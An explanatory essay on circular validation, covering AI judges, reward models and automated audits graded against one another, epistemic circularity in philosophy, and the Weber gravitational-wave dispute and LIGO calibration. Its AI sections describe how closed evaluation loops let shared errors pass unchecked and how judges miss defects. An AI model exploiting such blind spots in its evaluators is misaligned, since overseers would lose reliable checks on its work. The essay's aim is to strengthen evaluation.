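# Circular validation when AI evaluators and AI systems are calibrated against each other

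## What is circular validation, and when does it do harm?

Circular validation means checking a system with an evaluator whose own trustworthiness rests on that system, or on something that shares its errors. Physicists faced this problem around 1970, when they had to decide whether Joseph Weber's detectors had picked up gravitational waves and nobody had a detector already known to work. The problem is now common in artificial intelligence because AI systems grade, train and audit one another. Some developers also build automated alignment pipelines, in which AI systems propose, carry out and grade changes meant to make models behave as intended. When the evaluator and the system make the same mistake on the same case, called a shared error, their results agree, so every check can pass while the mistake remains.

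### How one AI system comes to grade another

Language models write far more than people can read, so developers leave much of the grading to AI judges, which are language models that score or compare the outputs of AI systems. A developer can set up a judge with little more than an instruction. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical one, which tells the model to act as an impartial judge between two assistants' answers, to weigh their helpfulness, accuracy and depth among other things, to disregard order and length, and to end with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The instruction contains no correct answer, so unless the developer supplies one, the judge relies on what it learned in training to decide what is accurate.

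Developers train a reward model on pairs of outputs to predict which one a rater preferred. The rater may be a person or an AI judge. The reward model then scores new outputs, and a training procedure adjusts another model so that its outputs score higher. The rater's mistakes therefore end up in the behaviour of the model being trained. In an automated audit, an AI agent questions a target model over many conversations, looks for deception or other unwanted behaviour, and writes up what it finds. A second model often scores the write-up.

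Developers usually validate a judge by having people label a sample of the same outputs and counting how often the judge agrees with them. The people's labels serve as reference labels, which are treated as correct when a judge is tested. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, included the correct answer in the judge's instruction, so the judge had little to do beyond comparing two texts. One human annotator then relabeled 50 outputs per model for each type of question. Agreement was 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% on the three types.

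A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge wrongly accepts answers or wrongly rejects them. The legal question-answering study *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the full breakdown for a judge that marked GPT-4o's answers. The judge and human raters both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, which makes 88.3% agreement. The judge was stricter than the humans. It rejected an answer they accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one they rejected in 0.9%. These figures imply a sensitivity (the share of good outputs the judge passes) of 85% and a specificity (the share of bad outputs it rejects) of about 97%.

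In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a policy assistant for students, the judge, GPT-5.4, was more lenient than the human raters. It gave the assistant's answers an average of 1.442 out of 2 for correctness, while the raters gave 1.240. They agreed only slightly on individual answers, with a kappa of 0.144 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). On groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support an answer), the two averages were close, at 1.667 and 1.632, but kappa was only 0.400, since two graders can reach the same average while disagreeing about many of the answers.

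Figures like these make calibration possible. Calibrating a judge means establishing how its verdicts compare with known reference values and correcting for the difference. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, such as pooling the results of several prompts, without modelling the judge's error rates.

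### The smallest loop

Without human ratings, a model and its judge can form a closed system. Model A writes answers and ranks them, and developers train judge B on those answers and rankings. B then scores new answers from A, and the developers train A to produce answers that score well. By the end, B gives high scores to nearly everything A writes, and the developers report this agreement as validation of both models.

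For example, the panes in medieval church windows are often thicker at the bottom because medieval glassmakers produced sheets of uneven thickness and glaziers often set the heavy edge downwards. A popular but false explanation is that glass is a very slow liquid and has sagged over the centuries. Suppose that A learned the false explanation from the web and B learned it from A. When A gives that explanation, B gives it a high mark, and the record shows a success. If A happens to give the true explanation in one of its attempts, B marks it down and training makes A less likely to give it again, which is worse than overlooking an error.

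Such a loop can look healthy even when errors remain. In an invented example, A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. B shares six of A's ten errors and marks the other four answers wrong, so it approves 96. Training A on B's scores fixes those four, and B now approves all 100 answers, though only 94 are correct. The improvement is real, and spot-checks of the four corrected answers would confirm it. But B's scores don't reveal the remaining six errors, so nothing in further rounds of the same training would push A to correct them. A person with a reliable answer key who checked 50 of the 100 answers at random would find three of the six errors on average. Such a person is an anchor, meaning a source of correction that can contradict the systems being checked and whose errors don't depend on them.

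*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that in medicine, too, a judge built on a GPT model may give high scores to clinical text written by another GPT model, because models in the same family tend to have similar training data and similar gaps in knowledge. Researchers have begun to measure how often this happens. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which concerns the automatic scoring of written reports, points out that the loop can also arise by accident, when the same underlying model or a similar prompt is used in two places in a pipeline.

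### When a circle is harmful

Nearly all measurement relies on some theory of how the instrument works, so banning all circularity would rule out too much. *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, by the philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2025), defines inferential circularity more narrowly. It occurs when a theoretical assumption T plays a constitutive role in a measurement, and the outcome of that measurement then serves as evidence for T. T may therefore appear in an experiment without making it circular. Whether the experiment is circular depends on the role T plays in it and on the context surrounding it.

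Their toy example, taken from Allan Franklin, is a mercury thermometer. Someone wants to test whether substances expand as they get hotter, and measures the temperature with a column of mercury. The thermometer converts the expansion of mercury into a temperature reading, so every reading already depends on the hypothesis. The remedy is to calibrate it against a thermometer that works by some other effect, though Hasok Chang's history of thermometry shows that this was hard to achieve.

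Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment looks similar but is harmless. Millikan made assumptions about the charge of the electron while measuring the electric charge on tiny drops of oil. James Woodward, whom Doboszewski and Elder follow here, argues that these assumptions did not dictate the outcome, because Millikan could still have found that charge does not come in fixed units, or that the unit has no single stable value.

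Doboszewski and Elder draw two warning signs from such cases. Trouble arises when the assumptions built into a method rule out a contrary result, or make one very unlikely whether or not the assumptions are true. It may also arise when there is no independent check on the process that relies on the assumption, because nobody can separate the bias from the finding. Gravitational-wave astronomy has such a check in some cases but not others. Some searches look for signals that match templates computed from general relativity, while others look for bursts of excess power without templates, and the two kinds can confirm each other. But there is no template-free way to infer the masses and spins of the black holes that produced a signal. On the question about glass, the loop between A and B shows both signs, because B was almost certain to approve the answer and nothing outside the pair checked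 it.

Whether a circle does harm also depends on what one wants to find out. Astronomers commonly assume a standard relativistic description of the space around a black hole. That assumption may do no harm in a study of how gas falls into the hole, but it risks making a test of general relativity circular. Similarly, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes that an AI judge that is insensitive to some property of a text can still work well if the evaluation doesn't measure that property. For example, B's false belief about glass does no harm if B only marks spelling.

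A loop can even strengthen the evidence for the theory it assumes. Doboszewski and Elder cite George Smith's account of Newtonian astronomy. Astronomers calculated orbits by assuming Newton was right, found small discrepancies with their observations, and explained them by adding the pull of further bodies. As this kept working with ever more precise observations, the evidence for the theory grew. But the theory could not change the observations that revealed the discrepancies. In the smallest loop, the discrepancies are B's low marks, and training A on B's marks is designed to eliminate them.

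### Alston's circle, Vogel's gauge and Titelbaum's jester

Philosophers have argued about a purer version of the problem, in which a source of belief is used to establish its own reliability. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to compile a track record of perceptual beliefs that turned out to be true, but this itself requires perception. To check someone's belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, somebody has to look. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, since somebody must then look at the photograph.

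Alston distinguished this from logical circularity, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. The list of goldfinches and trees does not include "perception is reliable", but we rely on that claim in practice when we accept the items on the list. Alston called this epistemic circularity and concluded that it need not prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. If a perceptual belief can be justified without first proving that perception is reliable, then the premises can be justified and can support the conclusion. However, the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who truly doubts perception, since that person will also doubt the premises.

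In later work, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston added that the same can be said of crystal-ball gazing, because if it is reliable, its own track record will show that it is. The argument therefore does not help us distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that do not, which is the whole purpose of validating an AI judge. Moreover, Alston tolerated circularity for what he called basic sources, those for which every good argument must draw on the source itself. Perception may well be one, but an AI judge usually is not, because a person can check its answers independently, for example by looking up how medieval glass was made. Alston's argument weakens the case against a closed loop only where AI outputs cannot be checked any other way.

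Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 concerns a source that is plainly not basic. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, though she has no reason to think it is reliable. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) describes her reasoning day by day. On the first day the gauge reads full, so Roxanne concludes that the tank is full and hence that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. After ten days she concludes that the gauge has been right every time and infers that it is reliable. Although every reading was correct and her conclusion is true, the procedure was worthless because she never looked into the tank.

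Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that Roxanne's mistake was to run a "no-lose investigation". An investigation into a claim is no-lose when the inquirer starts without justification for the claim, knows in advance that the investigation will not justify its denial, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. He orders the jester to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is right and convincing inventions if it is wrong. Even if every tale is true, the king learns nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard such tales either way. A developer who trains A to do well on B's evaluations and then cites those results as evidence is in much the same position.

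Vogel anticipated an objection to this diagnosis, that the process by which people know they are conscious can never give the result "not conscious", yet nobody thinks it defective. Titelbaum replies that there is no earlier time at which a person lacks justification for believing that they are conscious, so the case does not meet the definition. Barnett instead faults Roxanne for trusting an unverified gauge on the first day, even about the fuel. For AI evaluation, Barnett's view implies that B's scores are not evidence on any subject until someone has reason to think B reliable, while Titelbaum's argument by itself implies only that the way B was tested is faulty. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, are more permissive than either. They reject a blanket ban on Roxanne's type of reasoning and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the bad cases.

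### Can mutual support justify anything?

Coherentists deny that justification is a chain that needs a first link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that, on their view, a whole system of beliefs is justified by how well the beliefs fit together, and a single belief by its place in the system. C. I. Lewis compared this to a trial in which several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. No single witness would be enough for a verdict, but their agreement is hard to explain unless the story is true. Might A and B support each other in this way?

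Probability theory gives a fairly definite answer. Let A₁ be the claim that an answer is correct, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports in its favour. If the reports are independent once the truth of A₁ is fixed, Bayes's theorem gives:

odds of A₁ after both reports = odds before × P(E₁ given A₁)/P(E₁ given not-A₁) × P(E₂ given A₁)/P(E₂ given not-A₁)

Suppose each witness is slightly informative, so that each ratio is 1.5. Starting from even odds, one report raises the probability to 60% and the second raises it to 69%. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 60%. If each report is worthless on its own, both ratios are 1 and agreement changes nothing. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility where there was none. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved that it cannot, given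 the definitions of independence and lack of credibility above, though Huemer has since argued for other definitions.

So mutual support can justify a belief, provided that each party has some contact with the truth and reaches its verdict separately. B learned what to approve from A, so its verdict on the glass question only repeats A's testimony. The older isolation objection to coherentism also applies, since two models can agree perfectly without any contact with the facts.

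### Is a model's judgment of model output circular by construction?

Some writers hold that no arrangement of this kind can work. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes software agents that consult tools, such as a database query or a second language model presented as a risk expert. The software records the replies from both as observations. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "semantic laundering" for the result, in which the software treats the second model's guess as a fact because it came through a trusted interface.

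Their theorem assumes that a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable statements of one type, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets statements from language models influence which statements it will assert. In the proof sketch, one model makes a claim and a tool passes it to a second model. The system records the second model's reply as an observation, which then helps determine the status of the original claim, so the justification is circular. The assumptions describe what they regard as the dominant design, but they do not claim that every design must satisfy them. A system avoids the circularity if it separates observers (sensors, database queries) from computations (sorting, filtering) and generators (language models), and does not count what generators produce as observation.

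They make a stronger claim about AI judges, arguing that the justification is circular "by construction" because the judge and the system it judges work with the same type of statement, and that neither a better model nor calibrating the judge removes this defect. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in networks of AI agents, similarly argues that checking a judge leads to a regress. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires true answers, and improving on partial answers requires either solving the original problem or finding a stronger judge, which must also be checked.

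Part of this has experimental support. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), researchers withheld from a judge the material that the judged system had to respect. The judge could not detect defects whose evidence lay in that material, and using a more capable judge did not make up for its absence. When the researchers used the uninformed judge's verdicts to guide repairs, the system ended up worse than it started on two of three sets of texts and showed no clear change on the third. The informed judge used for comparison was also a language model, so the difference came from the material supplied, not the kind of judge.

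The claim about calibration is weaker. In the legal study, human raters accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers overall, 98.6% of those the judge had passed, and about 28% of those it had failed. A model's verdict on a model's output was therefore strong evidence, and we know this because it was compared with the verdicts of people who had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Romanchuk and Bondar could fairly reply that those documents are the real observations and that the judge is still a generator. But a thermometer is also calibrated against something else, and that doesn't make its readings circular. Their scheme sorts statements by what produced them, whereas circularity depends on whether the errors have a common origin, which the scheme does not record. The figures apply only to answers like those tested, and may not hold once someone trains a model to score well with that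 judge.

The regress in *Pramana* is a version of what philosophers call the problem of the criterion, and it arises only if every check must be another judge. Software tests miss bugs, as *Pramana* observes, but they can still fail a program that an AI judge has approved, and that is enough to break a closed loop of validation.

Researchers who use AI judges have found workable precautions. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, human annotators, with agreement of at least 0.75, decide which way an edit to a text should move the correct verdict, because letting a model decide would amount to testing a model against itself. Three separate model families then generate, verify and judge the edits. *DoGMaTiQ* reports that tying the evaluation to source documents and using a different model family protected its method against a test designed to expose circularity, but the two measures were applied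 together, so their separate effects are unknown. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, accepts an AI judge "as a measured instrument, not as an unexamined source of truth". It recommends hiding the experimental condition from the judge, checking the judge against a varied human sample, and keeping at least one measure that involves no judge.

Calling a particular pipeline "circular" is less informative than asking whether the system could have failed the check and whether the check's errors are independent of the errors it is supposed to catch. A check can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A judge from a different company may reject many of A's answers and still accept A's wrong answer about sagging glass, because both companies trained their models on the same web pages. An expert on medieval windows would have caught that error, but not if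 the developers showed the expert only answers already known to be right.

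## How was the dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational waves settled?

By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, and sociologists and philosophers have argued ever since about what justified the rejection. Some of the physicists' checks would have been sound whether or not the waves existed, but others depended on assumptions about what a real wave would look like, which was part of the dispute.

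### Weber's aluminium bars

General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders. One pictured in Physics Today in 1969 was 153 cm long and 96 cm in diameter. The cylinders hung from wires in a vacuum, with stacks of lead and rubber to absorb vibrations from the ground. A passing wave should make a cylinder ring at its natural frequency of about 1,660 cycles per second, and crystals attached to the surface converted any ringing into a voltage.

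A bar at room temperature also vibrates when no wave is present. The energy of this thermal vibration fluctuates at random around an average of kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. To tell waves from noise, Weber ran a second detector at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and looked for coincidences, moments when both outputs crossed a threshold together. In one 81-day period he counted 17 coincidences between two detectors, five among three and three among four. He estimated that one pair of the three-detector coincidences would occur by chance only once in 70 million years.

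Weber's group later used a computer to measure how many coincidences were accidental. The computer counted coincidences between the two detectors' records, then shifted one record by 0.1 seconds and counted again, repeating this for longer delays. A real wave reaches both sites at almost the same moment, so shifting a record removes the real coincidences and leaves the accidental ones. Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973), in *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments*, reported 731 coincidences at zero delay over 27.5 days, against an average of 538 at other delays. The excess of 193, about seven a day, was 7 standard deviations.

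Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts the rate of Weber's reported pulses at about 1,000 times what calculations from general relativity allowed. Levine and Garwin (1975), in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector*, explained that if the pulses came from our galaxy, each one meant that a large fraction of the Sun's mass had turned into gravitational radiation. At that rate the galaxy would lose much of its mass in about 100 million years, yet other evidence put its age at about 10 billion years.

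That argument depended on an assumption about the source of the waves, and one striking observation seemed to support Weber. His events appeared to follow a 24-hour cycle that matched the detectors' orientation towards the centre of the galaxy. James Levine, who built a rival detector with Richard Garwin at IBM, later recalled that this pattern was the main reason he and others repeated the experiment. The pattern later disappeared, and Franklin points out that it was the wrong one anyway. The Earth doesn't block gravitational waves, so a real source should have produced a 12-hour cycle.

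### The experimenter's regress

Six other groups looked for Weber's waves and found none. At IBM, Levine and Garwin recorded 41 million measurements over 27 days in December 1973, and only one stood well above the thermal noise. The sociologist Harry Collins, who began interviewing the physicists in 1972, argued that six failures to replicate Weber's result were not enough to reject it.

Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, called the problem the experimenter's regress. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether detectable gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. But to know that a detector was good, they had to see whether it got the right result, which depended on whether those waves were there. A group that found nothing might have shown that Weber was wrong, or might have built a poor detector.

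Most experiments escape the regress because people already agree on what counts as success. Collins had also studied a physicist named Harrison, who had great trouble building a type of gas laser even though he had built one before. Nobody argued about whether the laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Weber's critics had no comparable way to tell whether a detector worked, and developers have no comparable way to tell whether an AI judge works when they test it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

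The six null results were also open to question, since Weber criticised all of them and other physicists criticised five. When Collins asked scientists why they trusted one experiment over another, they mentioned the experimenter's honesty, personality, nationality and past failures, and the prestige of the university. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whose findings were valid. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on the chapter, Feiten points out that this does not follow, because scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones are available.

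### Pulses of known energy

Calibration is the usual way out of such a regress. Physicists feed the detector a surrogate signal, an artificial input that stands in for the thing they hope to detect, and see whether it registers. Levine and Garwin placed a metal plate near one end of their bar and applied a voltage, which pulled on the bar with a force they could calculate. They introduced 100 pulses at random times, each with an energy of 3kT, and their normal program searched for them without being told where they were. It found 98. (Gravitational-wave observatories have since used secret false signals, called blind injections, to test their analysts as well.)

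Franklin reports that Weber's critics recovered pulses of known energy in this way, while Weber's method of analysis failed to detect them, both when Weber used it and when the critics did. The two sides processed their data differently. Suppose that a vector v describes the bar's vibration, with its length giving the amplitude and its direction giving the phase, or timing. A pulse adds a small vector d. The critics used a "linear" algorithm, which in its simplest form estimated d directly:

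d = v(t + T) − e^(−δ) v(t)

Here t is the time, T is the interval between measurements (24 milliseconds at IBM), not the temperature, and δ accounts for the natural decay of the vibration. The existing vibration cancels out, so a pulse of a given size produces the same reading however the bar was vibrating beforehand.

Weber preferred a "nonlinear" algorithm that tracked changes in the bar's energy, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude. When a pulse arrives, that square changes by

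|v + d|² − |v|² = 2v·d + |d|²

The term 2v·d depends on how the pulse lines up with the existing vibration, so the same pulse may raise the energy, lower it or leave it almost unchanged.

Franklin's statement that Weber could not detect calibration pulses needs some qualification, because Weber's method could detect some pulses, though it missed most of them. Weber and colleagues published their own calibration in 1973, also using an electrostatic force. They estimated that their pair of detectors would register 20% of pulses with energy kT, 5% of those with a tenth of that energy and 1% of those with a sixtieth.

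Weber conceded that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses, the kind that most physicists expected and that the calibrations used. But his own algorithm found more coincidences in his data, so he inferred that real gravitational waves must arrive as longer pulses. This reasoning was circular, because he took the disputed coincidences as evidence of what the waves were like and then used that description to defend the method that had produced the coincidences. His conclusion could still have been true, and the calibration pulses alone could not rule it out.

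Collins concludes that calibration assumes the surrogate signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the real one, and that in a controversy somebody can reject that assumption. For example, an electrostatic force pulls on one end of a bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One physicist tried to avoid this objection by spinning a small bar near the detector, so that its changing gravitational pull would act on the whole cylinder. Collins replies that Weber could have rejected this too, because at such short range the effect is ordinary gravitational attraction, not a wave. In his view, Weber weakened his own case by accepting electrostatic calibration, and "the control on interpretation", rather than the test itself, broke the regress. The same objection applies when researchers plant faults in AI models to test an auditor, since a planted fault may not resemble a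 natural one.

Franklin accepts part of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he calls the gravitational-wave case unusual, because in most experiments the surrogate signal is clearly adequate. When there is doubt, he says, physicists work hard to show that it is.

If real waves were long pulses that only Weber's algorithm could pick up, his critics should have found them by running that algorithm on their own data. They tried this and still found nothing. Ronald Drever, another experimenter, searched for longer pulses directly, also without success. A collaboration between Munich and Frascati ran the search closest to Weber's. In 1974, Weber had cited it as the only other group to have observed a significant number of coincidences. In the collaboration's final report in 1978, Kafka and Schnupp described an experiment as similar to Weber's as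 possible. They used both a linear algorithm and a close approximation to Weber's, and found no sign of a common influence on the two detectors.

Weber had also suggested in 1970 that a bar might store energy which a gravitational wave could release, making the detector far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever's group tested this in two ways. For two months they injected pulses too weak to register, to see whether stored energy would amplify any of them, and it never did. They then injected five equal pulses in succession. If the bar had a limited store of energy, the later pulses should have come out weaker, but they all came out the same. A determined defender could still say that only a real gravitational wave would release the energy, but there was no independent reason to believe this.

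### Errors in the Maryland data

Other criticisms did not depend on knowing what a gravitational wave looks like. Garwin set them out in a December 1974 letter, which Physics Today published with Weber's reply as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found an error in Weber's computer program, which divided the data into blocks of 1,000 intervals of 0.1 seconds each. If one detector crossed its threshold in the first or last interval of a block, the program wrongly matched that event with the next event at the other detector, whenever it occurred. Douglass showed that this error had created nearly all of the supposedly real coincidences on one four-day tape.

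Another error concerned time zones. Lee and Weber (1974), in *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, reported 391 coincidences between the Maryland and Rochester detectors over seven days, where they expected 338 by chance. Garwin's letter describes a Maryland–Rochester excess of 2.6 standard deviations and explains that Weber's group had wrongly assumed both laboratories kept the same time. One used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the matched events were four hours apart. According to Garwin, Weber acknowledged the mistake.

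The group had accidentally run a test whose correct answer was known. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and crosses from Maryland to Rochester in a fraction of a second, so records taken four hours apart should show no more coincidences than chance would produce. If the analysis is fixed in advance, random noise produces an excess as large as 2.6 standard deviations about once in 200 attempts. Such an excess is much more likely if the analysts try several methods and report the best result.

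Levine showed how strong this effect could be by generating two streams of random numbers. He divided them into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for each stream, which gave nine combinations per segment. For each segment he kept the combination with the most coincidences at zero delay. The combined data showed 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, an apparent signal of six standard deviations from random numbers alone. The test showed that a reader could not interpret Weber's standard deviations without knowing how he had chosen his thresholds, though it did not prove that he had chosen them in this way.

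Garwin also argued that the plot of coincidences had the wrong shape. Weber's electronics included a filter that responded too slowly to mark the time of a pulse to within 0.1 seconds. Levine simulated the equipment and found that real pulses would produce excess coincidences at several neighbouring delays, whereas Weber's published excess was confined to a single interval.

Weber replied that his group had promptly corrected the programming error, and that two other laboratories had made larger mistakes when they processed the same tape. He wrote that after 14 months of comparison the laboratories had reached reasonable agreement, and that the tape still showed eight events a day. He thought the computing errors had affected the politics of the experiment but not its physics. He also said that he had never based a claim entirely on computer analysis of one series of tapes, and that a review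 of the Rochester data showed an even larger excess. He added that Garwin's detectors appeared to be the least sensitive of nine then operating.

Weber and his collaborators answered the charge about thresholds more fully in 1976, when they published results for a range of thresholds and found an excess at all of them, from 2.1 to more than 4 standard deviations. Franklin acknowledges that nobody tried to rebut this paper, and suggests that it could only have been checked if another physicist had reanalysed Weber's data. The critics had already checked one another's work in this way, exchanging data and programs and confirming one another's results.

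Physicists could find the programming error and the clock error, and run the test on random numbers, without knowing whether the disputed waves existed. A program that pairs events from different times is faulty either way. These findings removed much of the support for Weber's claim, but they could not show that no such waves were reaching the Earth. To show that, physicists needed null results from detectors of known sensitivity, and they knew the sensitivity only through calibration. Collins's objection about surrogate signals therefore applies to the claim that Weber's waves did not exist, but not to the claim that his evidence was bad.

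### Did evidence or rhetoric end the debate?

Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, gives Garwin a central role in ending the dispute. He argues that the early null results were ambiguous, because an experimenter who found nothing could attribute this to either the absence of waves or a lack of skill. Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others then did the same. Garwin was deliberately blunt, and a member of his group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a null result "would have just sunk without trace".

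Inside Science describes a confrontation that Douglass recalled from a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974. Before speaking, Garwin offered to sit down if either Weber or Douglass, who had become Weber's collaborator, would stand up and admit the error. Neither did, so Garwin gave his talk. This fits Collins's picture of a campaign, but Douglass also said that Garwin acted because Weber had been told of the error and had not retracted the claim. On that account, the campaign was a response to evidence.

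Franklin holds that the physicists made a reasoned judgment. His grounds, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), are that the critics had cross-checked their results, calibrated their detectors and tried Weber's algorithm, while Weber's analysis contained several serious faults. Franklin considers the decision reasonable even though no formal rule sets how many faults are too many.

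In a 1994 reply, Collins denied having argued that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he defines a more limited position, methodological relativism. He argues that data cannot force agreement in the short term as long as some scientists are willing to dispute the interpretation, so sociologists should explain how scientists came to agree without citing the truth of their conclusion. This is a rule for doing sociology, and Collins says nobody knows whether nature forces the right conclusion in the long run. When the LIGO observatories picked up a signal in September 2015, he decided within days that it was real.

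By 2016 Franklin and Collins were writing together. They say they no longer disagree about deep principles, but about historical method and what the people involved intended. Collins relied on interviews and Franklin largely on published papers, which partly explains why Collins found so much persuasion and Franklin so much evidence. Their accounts also answer different questions. Garwin's bluntness may well explain why the argument ended around 1975 rather than several years later, but not why the physicists were right to end it.

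Collins's claim that no scientific criteria were available is harder to defend, because both sides accepted that the program contained an error, and Weber corrected it. Franklin's case also has a weakness, because he relies on calibration even though he admits that the surrogate signal was open to question in this episode. The abstract of *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes a middle position, that the dispute was both social and evidential. The experiments alone may not have forced a resolution, but physicists also had reasons to trust some experimenters more than others. This makes some of the unscientific criteria in Collins's interviews more defensible, since an experimenter's past failures are evidence about the next result, although nationality is not.

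### When calibration is part of the measurement

Franklin's defence works best when physicists finish calibrating an instrument before they use it. The philosopher Slobodan Perović argued in 2017 that physicists only partly follow this order at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they begin by checking the detectors against well-understood phenomena, but calibration continues during the experiment and gradually becomes part of the measurement.

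The top quark, for example, decays into other particles, including a W boson, whose mass physicists know from many earlier experiments. They can use that mass to calibrate the detector's energy readings, then use the corrected readings from the same collisions to measure the top quark's mass.

Perović argues that Collins's regress relies on too crude a picture of how calibration and measurement are related. He likens the initial checks to calibrating a mercury thermometer against a gas one, and calibration during the experiment to comparing mercury thermometers whose containers are made of different materials. An error in the shared assumption about how mercury expands could affect all the mercury thermometers, but comparing them can still reveal errors that come from their containers. A check can therefore be partly independent, and may catch some errors but not others.

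Other philosophers have asked whether the regress has to be stopped completely. Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, see it as a new version of the ancient debate about scepticism, which would make it a problem for knowledge in general and not only for experiments. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), agrees with Franklin that a useful calibration uses a signal other than the one the experiment is designed to detect, but accepts that some earlier procedure must first establish that signal. In practice, physicists stop the regress by adopting provisional assumptions, which later results can force them to revise.

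Such assumptions work best when both sides of a dispute already accept them. Livengood and Edwards (2019), in *Calibrating Chromatography*, describe an early twentieth-century dispute over Mikhail Tswett's new technique for studying chlorophyll. Tswett had neither a theory of why it worked nor a standard calibration experiment, but they argue that he showed it was reliable by appealing to facts about materials that chemists already accepted. Weber and his critics disagreed about pulse shapes, algorithms and detector sensitivity, but none of them thought that a gravitational wave could take four hours to travel from Maryland to Rochester.

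## How do gravitational-wave observatories check their detectors today?

Weber's critics knew how sensitive their detectors were because they had pushed on them with a known force. Today's observatories do the same far more precisely, and they trace the size of the push to a national standards laboratory whose work does not depend on gravitational waves. Physicists can establish from this how far a mirror moved, but not what moved it or whether general relativity describes the wave correctly. They have therefore also tested their own analysts with false signals, and they search for waves without assuming what shape they will have.

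### Pushing a mirror with light

LIGO has two US detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan work the same way. Each detector sends laser light down two perpendicular arms several kilometres long, with a mirror hanging at the far end of each arm. A passing gravitational wave changes the difference between the arm lengths by about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. The detector's output is an electrical signal, and a control system constantly pushes the mirrors back into place, so physicists have to work out how much motion a given output represents.

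They do this with a photon calibrator, a second laser that shines on the end mirror and pushes it. Light carries momentum, so a mirror recoils when light bounces off it. The force is

F = 2P cos θ / c

where P is the power of the reflected light, θ is the angle at which the light strikes the mirror (measured from head-on) and c is the speed of light. The 2 is there because the light reverses direction. Operators make the power rise and fall at a steady frequency, which makes the mirror swing back and forth. Above about 20 cycles per second a hanging mirror moves almost exactly as if it were floating free, and the size of the swing is

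x = 2P cos θ / (M c ω²)

where M is the mirror's mass and ω is 2π times the frequency. LIGO's mirrors have a mass of about 40 kg and θ is 8.7 degrees. If the power varies by one watt either side of its average, 100 times a second, the mirror moves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres each way. Nothing in this calculation depends on what general relativity predicts about gravitational waves.

The mass and the angle are easy to measure to better than 0.1%, but the power is harder. *Fiducial displacements with improved accuracy for the global network* (Bhattacharjee, Lecoeuche et al., 2020) describes how LIGO measured it for the observing run of April 2019 to March 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calibrates a light sensor called the Gold Standard once a year. Staff at Hanford use the Gold Standard to calibrate several Working Standards, one for each observatory. They then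 take a Working Standard to the end of each arm and use it to calibrate the sensor that monitors the photon calibrator. An unbroken chain of calibrations therefore links the mirror to NIST.

To compare two sensors, the Hanford team splits a laser beam and puts one sensor in each half. The halves are never exactly equal, so the team swaps the sensors and measures again. Let W and G be the two sensors' readings per watt, and let P₁ and P₂ be the powers of the two halves. The first measurement gives the ratio WP₁/GP₂ and the second gives WP₂/GP₁. Multiplying these ratios cancels the powers and leaves (W/G)², so the team doesn't need to know how the beam divides.

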